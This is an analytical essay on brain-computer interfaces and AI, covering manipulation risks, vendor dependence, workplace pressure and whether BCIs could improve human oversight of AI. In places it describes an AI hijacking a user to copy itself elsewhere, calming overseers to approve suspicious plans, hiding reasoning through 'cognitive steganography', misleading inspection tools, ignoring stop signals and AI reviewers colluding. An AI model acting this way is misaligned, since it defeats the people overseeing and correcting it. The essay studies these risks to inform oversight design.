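An AI could itself attack people who use BCIs to keep pace with it. Developers hope to limit what an untrusted AI can do by confining it to computers. niplav argues that write access to a person's nervous system would undermine this confinement, because the AI might hijack the person and use them to run copies of itself elsewhere. People have long experience with manipulation through speech but none with hostile signals sent straight to their neurons. Limiting the AI to a few brain regions might not help much, since the regions constantly influence one another.

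Nobody has demonstrated anything close to taking control of a person's brain, and the memory implants tested so far are far too imprecise to write a plan or a belief into it.

Influencing a person might take much less precision than implanting a belief. Doctors have documented impulsive behaviour and mania in some Parkinson's patients with brain stimulators, which shows that fairly crude stimulation can change how people act. If an AI could make its overseer slightly calmer whenever they looked at a suspicious plan, the overseer might approve work they should have stopped.

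Users might also find it hard to notice that they are being manipulated. Musk's test for a successful merge with AI is that the AI's ideas feel like the user's own. Someone who can't tell the two apart has lost an important way of recognising manipulation.

According to niplav, read-only access would prevent this kind of takeover, although it might help the AI learn about human psychology faster. For example, an AI that saw its overseer's doubts as they arose could learn which explanations made them go away, then present those on an ordinary screen. No one has shown that an AI can do this with brain signals, but a cautious design would still keep an overseer's neural data away from the AI they are checking, and would leave out the stimulation circuits instead of disabling them in software.

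These precautions rule out much of what supporters of a merge want. Training an AI on its overseer's reactions requires giving it data on those reactions, and Bashkansky's plan for faster thinking requires writing to the brain. niplav adds that an AI whose aims conflict with its user's would have a reason to remove anyone who could override it. A merge would therefore be safe only with an AI that was already aligned, or at least one that did not pursue its aims so single-mindedly.

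### Depending on one company

An implant needs software, repairs and sometimes replacement parts, usually from the company that made it. Software updates can help the user, as when better software made up for the displaced threads in Arbaugh's implant. But the company can also change how the implant works, or stop supporting it.

Patients have already suffered when companies stopped supporting their implants. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, received an experimental brain implant that warned her of approaching seizures. Its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, and she had the device removed although she wanted to keep it. Second Sight, a US company, stopped supporting the retinal implants that had given more than 350 blind people some artificial vision. Some of those implants later failed, and their users had nowhere to get them repaired.

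A healthy person who relied on an implant for work would face a similar risk, since losing the device could mean losing their job. Someone overseeing an AI would have a further problem if their implant's maker also had a stake in that AI. OpenAI, for example, has invested in Merge Labs. Nothing suggests that either company plans to misuse the connection, but an update to a decoder could change which of the user's reactions reach the AI, and the user would have little chance of checking it.

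The MIND Act, a bill printed in the Congressional Record, warns that combining neurotechnology, AI and digital platforms in one company could leave users without enough transparency or control. It asks the FTC to consider policies for supporting BCI users in the long term, such as common technical standards and maintenance after a trial ends. Common standards would let another company take over a failed manufacturer's implants if someone was willing to pay.

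### Pressure on workers

No employer is known to require brain implants, and no implant yet makes a healthy worker more productive. Employers have tried weaker forms of monitoring. In 2018 the *South China Morning Post* reported that some Chinese companies put sensors in workers' caps to track their emotional states, though the sensors probably could not do this reliably. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that some manufacturers use eye tracking to record what workers pay attention to.

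If implants made people more productive, employers could pressure workers to get them without ordering anyone to, by setting targets that only people with implants could meet or by promoting those people first. Each worker would then have a good reason to accept surgery, even if all of them would prefer that nobody had it. By Bloomberg's account, Merge Labs' investors seem to expect something like this.

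An implant is also much harder to give up than a laptop or other work equipment, because removing it takes another operation. If an employer had paid for the device and its maintenance, the worker might feel unable to leave the job. Vermont's list of rights includes the right to change one's mind about neurotechnology, but that right would mean little to a worker who couldn't afford the operation or the loss of income.

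Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* describes an Illinois bill that would extend genetic privacy rules for employers and insurers to neural data and let people sue for violations. The bill would limit what an employer could learn from an implant, but it would not directly address targets that workers can meet only with one. UNESCO's call to ban indirect as well as direct pressure is therefore important.

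### Unequal access

Musk wants billions of people to have an AI extension, but the first users would probably be rich people, or employees of companies and governments that could pay. If the devices raised earnings, early users could spend the extra money on better ones, and the gap between them and everyone else would grow. UNESCO asks governments to promote broad access and to ensure that neurotechnology does not create new inequalities.

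Whether neurotechnology would widen the differences between people depends on how powerful the devices are. The stimulation methods tested so far tend to help people with weaker memory or slower learning most, so wide use of them might narrow those differences. That could change if a future implant multiplied its user's abilities. A small group of augmented people might then be the only ones able to follow what advanced AI was doing, and everyone else would have to trust them. Public funding could widen access, but neurosurgeons can operate on only a limited number of people, and some people could not safely have the surgery.

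### Use by authoritarian states

An authoritarian government could use neural data to look for disloyalty, or use stimulation to suppress it. niplav cites a 2020 essay in which a writer called Jack treats BCIs as a possible cause of a stable, worldwide totalitarian regime. Jack reasons that dictatorships have always had trouble knowing what people privately think, and that a technology that solved this could make organised resistance nearly impossible.

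Current devices are far from able to do this. Jerry Tang and colleagues found that their fMRI decoder needed hours of recordings from each person and worked badly when people resisted, for example by silently counting or telling themselves a different story. A government might be able to force someone into a scanner, but it would find it harder to make them cooperate. Implants record better signals, but using them on a whole population against its will would require forced surgery on everyone.

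However, a government can use a device that does not work well. Police forces have used lie detectors for decades despite serious doubts about their accuracy. Suppose that a brain scan for disloyalty were right 90% of the time, and that 100 people in a town of 10,000 opposed the government. The scan would flag 90 of them, but it would also flag 990 loyal people, so about 11 of every 12 people flagged would be loyal. People who knew about the scans might censor their private thoughts even if the scans could not detect them.

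Democratic governments could misuse neural data too, but most of the state laws above regulate businesses. Morrison Foerster describes another Vermont bill, H.791, that would restrict how public agencies collect, use and disclose this data.

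## Whether enhanced people could oversee advanced AI

Some people might accept the risks of a BCI if it let them keep control of advanced AI. Oversight involves saying what the AI should do, reading what it did, judging whether that was right, and stepping in if it was not. A BCI helps with one of these tasks only if it removes whatever limits the overseer, which is rarely the speed of the link between brain and computer.

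### Saying what is wanted

Giving instructions is already quick compared with the work that follows. If someone spends five minutes dictating a task that keeps an AI agent busy for eight hours, a neural link ten times as fast saves four and a half minutes. Working out what to ask for often takes longer than saying it, and people may discover what they want only when they see a result they dislike.

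A BCI might help more by recording wishes that people struggle to put into words. niplav describes a scheme in which an AI shows someone possible outcomes, the BCI records how desirable each one seems to them, and the AI pursues those with the highest ratings. But niplav doubts that the brain keeps its ultimate goals separate from the habits and intermediate goals that serve them. For example, a manager who wants a project to succeed might feel pleased whenever its progress chart goes up, and an AI that learned only from that pleasure could end up improving the chart instead of the project.

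niplav also suggests leaving long-term planning to people with BCIs and short-term planning to AI, since long-term plans may be where an AI's aims are most likely to go wrong. This might well be safer, but people can set long-term plans in ordinary words. The hard part is building a capable AI that does no long-term planning of its own.

### Reading what the AI did

People fall furthest behind in reading. Suppose an overseer reads 240 words a minute, a careful pace that is slower than the reading speeds Zheng and Meister use. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an English word averages about one and a third tokens. The overseer therefore reads

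240 ÷ 60 × 4/3 = 5.3 tokens per second

The typical model in e184's essay writes 100 tokens per second, about 19 times as fast as a person reads. In eight hours it would write 2.2 million words, which would take a human overseer 150 hours to read. A thousand such agents together would write about 19,000 times as fast as a person reads.

| AI agents | Share an ordinary reader can cover | Share a reader ten times as fast can cover |
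|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 part in 19 | About half |
| 10 | 1 part in 190 | 1 part in 19 |
| 1,000 | 1 part in 19,000 | 1 part in 1,900 |

Even the last column is optimistic, since the brain itself probably limits how fast people can take in meaning. Ten ordinary readers could cover as much as one enhanced reader, and an organisation could hire them now. The enhanced reader would have an advantage only on work that is hard to divide, such as a long argument whose last step depends on its first.

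Reading faster also wouldn't help people detect what an AI hides. niplav mentions "cognitive steganography", in which an AI conceals its real reasoning inside harmless-looking thoughts. An AI that understood the tools researchers use to inspect it might also make those tools display misleading information.

### Checking without reading everything

Overseers do not have to read everything, any more than a food inspector has to open every tin. They can check a random sample. If a share *f* of the AI's work is faulty and a reviewer recognises a fault with probability *p*, then after *n* checks

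chance of catching at least one fault = 1 − (1 − f × p)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of the work is faulty and the reviewer recognises every fault they see. After 300 random checks, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one fault, whether the agents produced ten thousand pieces of work or ten million. Faster reading would help reviewers catch rarer faults. A reviewer ten times as fast could make 3,000 checks in the same time and have the same chance of catching a fault that affected only 0.1% of the work.

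But judgement matters as much as speed. If the reviewer recognised only one fault in ten, 300 checks would give them a 26% chance of catching at least one. A tenfold increase in reading speed would just make up for the low recognition rate.

Random sampling works for frequent faults but is a poor defence against a single disaster. If one action in a million is catastrophic, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of including it, and 3,000 checks have a 0.3% chance. For rare dangers, overseers need software that scans every action and flags the suspicious ones. If a thousand agents together took a million actions a day and the software flagged one in 10,000, a person would have 100 cases to examine, with about five minutes for each in a working day. Safety would then depend mostly on what the software missed, which the person would never see, however fast they read. Summaries have the same weakness,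 because whoever writes them, often another AI, chooses what the overseer learns.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes spot checks of how well staff at AI companies understand the research they are responsible for. An independent auditor would pick an important piece of research and question the staff responsible, who would have to explain it without help from AI. An implant that supplied the answers would defeat the purpose of the audit. Staff would need to thoroughly understand the research's design and how the code behaves, but would not be expected to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour. If they failed, any development that depended on the research would stop until they understood it. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for advanced AI that requires this.

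### What happens when reviewers fall behind

Programming offers some of the best evidence on human review, because programmers routinely check one another's changes and their software keeps a record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of code changes each engineer completed with AI. The company reached that goal in ten months. By then, the total volume of changes had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times.

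| Share of code changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of changes had tripled, people commented on about 1.7 times as many as before. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

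Quality did not obviously suffer, since the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught enough of the problems, or people had been checking more than they needed to. Any damage might take longer to appear. He and his colleagues warn that their measures miss some defects and outages, as well as code that will be hard to maintain.

The load on each reviewer roughly doubled. A device that let people review twice as fast would have offset this only until the load doubled again. Reading faster may also not be what reviewers most need. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590. Among respondents who compared their reviews with those from before AI, 71% said they now focused more on higher-level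 matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they put more effort into checking that a change addressed the right problem.

Developers who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up, although those with the heaviest review loads may be the most likely to use it. The developers found organisational remedies most useful, such as employers giving people time and support for reviewing, and authors checking their own work before submitting it.

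AI companies face the same problem with higher stakes. Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues note that this definition does not require the person to understand the result. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They think the volume of AI's work could overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

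If they are right, faster reading would be useful for a while, because people could get through more text. But the companies need that help now, and BCIs cannot yet speed up reading.

### Judging whether it was right

An overseer who has read a plan still has to decide whether it is good. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) that teams of people and AI tend to perform worse than the better of the two alone. But most of the experiments they pooled used older AI, so the result might not hold for newer systems.

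Teams of people and generative AI still tend to perform worse than the better partner would alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on such teams. The teams beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of the better partner, compared with 0.23 in 2024. That difference is within the statistical uncertainty, so teamwork may not have got worse, but nothing suggests that it has improved. The newer figure rests on only 171 comparisons, and the researchers checked the agents' work on small samples of papers.

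In experiments, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association and could reflect other features of the experiments, but it gives some reason to keep the two roles distinct, and merging people with AI would blur them.

Average performance is also an incomplete measure of oversight. Suppose an AI decides correctly 99% of the time, but one decision in 1,000 would be disastrous. A person with a veto who wrongly blocked 5% of its good decisions would lower the average score, but could still be well worth having if they stopped most of the disasters. The pooled results do not show how often people would stop them. Recognising a disaster in time depends on judgement, and no experiment has shown that brain stimulation improves judgement on long, unfamiliar work.

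### Brain signals as feedback

A BCI might instead pass on a judgement the person has already made. When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential, which EEG can detect. The response is involuntary, so a BCI could signal that something was wrong without the person pressing a button.

Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, reviewed 13 studies in which people worked with robots and software detected the brain's electrical response to a mistake. Average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87% across the studies. In a simple choice task, the response begins with a dip in voltage about 80 milliseconds after the mistake, followed by a larger rise between 200 and 500 milliseconds. Waiting for the whole pattern takes around half a second, according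 to *Human in the collaborative loop*, a paper on controlling industrial robots.

These figures would look worse outside the laboratory. In most of the studies, researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes in 20% to 35% of trials. Suppose software is right 85% of the time, whether or not a mistake has occurred. If 300 of 1,000 actions are wrong, it raises 255 correct alarms and 105 false ones. If only ten are wrong, it raises about 17 false alarms for every correct one. A good AI would rarely make mistakes, so most of the alarms would be false.

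A learning system can tolerate some of this noise because it averages over many signals. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) used error signals to train a simulated robot arm to carry a can past obstacles. When the only feedback was a reward for finishing the task and penalties for collisions, the arm never succeeded in the last third of training. Adding the error signals raised its success rate to 39%, compared with 54% for detailed, hand-designed rewards.

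However, the software replayed EEG recordings of 12 people who had watched a different robot, not the simulated arm. Something in the simulation therefore presumably had to determine which moments counted as mistakes. If so, the result shows that a robot can learn from a signal as noisy as EEG, but not that people's reactions taught it anything the programmers had not already specified.

Giving the signal too much weight can also do harm. In a related experiment, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, calculated the robot's reward as

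total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

Here, *p* is the software's estimate of the probability that the observer saw a mistake, and *α* sets how much the estimate counts. The robot succeeded 22% of the time without brain signals and 37% with *α* at 0.3, but only 14% with *α* at 0.5, apparently because it became too cautious. Results varied so much between runs that the exact percentages are unreliable.

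*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested similar signals with generative AI, recording EEG from ten healthy people as they looked at AI-generated images. Software classified each person as satisfied or dissatisfied from the EEG, and was right 81% of the time. When it detected dissatisfaction, an AI rewrote the prompt and made another image. With one image generator, this raised the share of images people found satisfactory from 65% to 92%.

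Much of that improvement may have come from the extra attempts. Zhang and colleagues compared the final image with the first one, and rewriting the prompt might have helped even if the brain signal had been meaningless. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of attempts.

Conversation is harder to monitor, because it is often unclear exactly when a mistake occurs. Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, trained software to tell from their EEG whether each of two people agreed with a cursor's jumps on a grid. It was right 67% of the time for one and 64% for the other. But its output fluctuated continuously, even between jumps, so the researchers did not test statistically whether it could detect agreement in conversation.

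A deeper limitation of all these methods is that the brain responds to a mistake only if the person notices it. If an overseer misses a flaw in an AI's plan, there is no error signal to detect. Achanccaray and colleagues also describe experiments in which the response weakened when people were bored or had too much to do, both likely in a job that involves watching AI all day.

A system for self-driving cars avoids some of the practical problems. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) describes software that learns to predict the brain's response from images of the road, so nobody has to wear an EEG cap while the car drives. Recordings from a small group could in principle help train many cars. But the cars would learn from a prediction of how people would react, including any failure to notice a danger.

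### Stepping in

An order to stop is a single yes-or-no choice, so delay matters more than the link's information rate. In half a second, a robot moving at one metre per second travels 50 centimetres, and a language model writes 50 tokens. A person can press a button in a few tenths of a second, so an error signal would save little time at best.

One study that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed examined whether error signals in EEG could trigger an emergency stop on a robot arm. A quarter of a second of EEG worked best. But the researchers analysed the recordings afterwards, and the volunteers had no experience with robots. In another study, a person supervised a robot that was choosing where to drill. The system detected the error signal with only 54% accuracy, but the robot reached the correct target 97% of the time because the person could also correct it with hand gestures, which muscle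 sensors detected. The gestures probably contributed much more than the EEG.

Software agents can do irreversible damage, such as deleting files or sending money, faster than anyone can react. Making them wait for permission before such actions is a safer approach than relying on someone to stop them in time. But if a thousand agents each asked once an hour, one overseer would have 3.6 seconds for each request. A BCI that saved half a second per click would leave slightly more time to think, but still far too little to understand anything complicated. An organisation in this position would need more overseers or fewer requests.

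A stop signal must also work once it reaches the AI. If the AI could ignore the signal or had already copied itself elsewhere, stopping it through an implant would be no easier than stopping it with a switch.

### Other ways to extend oversight

BCIs have to compete with methods people can use today. AI-assisted review is already routine for code, and it can be scaled up by adding computing power rather than people. Its main weakness is that an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the AI it checks, or even cooperate with it. Researchers are developing protocols for using AI to supervise more capable AI, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

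Machine-checked proofs do the most to reduce how much an overseer has to read. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. If it accepts a proof that some software can never write to a protected file, the overseer does not have to read the proof, however long it is. They only have to read the statement it proves and decide whether that is what they need.

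Proofs therefore shift people's work from reading to specifying what they want. Engineers can define exactly what it means to leave a file alone, but nobody can yet define exactly what makes a medical plan good for patients. A proof about software also depends on assumptions about the hardware and everything else the software interacts with.

| Method | Readiness | As AI output grows | What people still have to do |
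|---|---|---|---|
| More human reviewers | Available now | Costs rise with the amount people check | Read and judge |
| AI-assisted review | In routine use for code | Needs more computing power | Judge aims and design, and test the AI reviewer |
| Machine-checked proofs | In use for mathematics and some software | Checking stays automatic | State exactly what must be true |
| Comprehension audits | Proposed | Sampling limits the cost | Understand and explain the work |
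| Faster reading through a BCI | Does not exist | A one-off gain | Judge whatever they read |
| Error signals from EEG | Laboratory experiments | Live use needs a person watching | Notice the mistake |

Even e184, which wants to build a BCI, sees "immense potential" in making AI explain itself better, aligning it more closely with people or slowing it down. The company believes changing people will eventually be necessary as well. It may be right if AI's best explanations become too difficult for anyone to follow, but a BCI would then have to improve people's understanding, which none has done.

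### Where a BCI might help

The remaining uses are narrow. Someone whose hands are both occupied while supervising a fast-moving robot could use their brain's error signals as a backup to an ordinary emergency stop. False alarms would be tolerable if each one only slowed the robot for a moment.

An EEG headset might also warn that a reviewer is overloaded. Mihić Zidar and colleagues tested this on two other people and distinguished mental arithmetic from rest with 68% and 81% accuracy. During a spelling contest with an AI, estimated workload rose as the words got harder, but the trend was statistically reliable for only one participant. An employer could learn more, without recording brain activity, by adding known mistakes to the work and counting how many the reviewer caught.

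The clearest case for EEG is an overseer with paralysis. Zhang and colleagues designed their system for people who have difficulty speaking or moving, but tested it only on healthy volunteers. By Wolpaw's formula, a yes-or-no answer that is right 81% of the time conveys about 0.3 bits, compared with one bit from a reliable switch, so anyone who can still control a finger or eye movement would do better with a switch or an eye tracker. EEG could be valuable to someone with no reliable movement left.

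With a speech implant, Casey Harrell averaged 56 words per minute at home. At that speed, a 100-word comment takes 107 seconds, compared with 38 for a healthy speaker. If an expert with ALS spent an hour studying an AI's plan before giving that comment, the slower speech would add just over a minute to the job.
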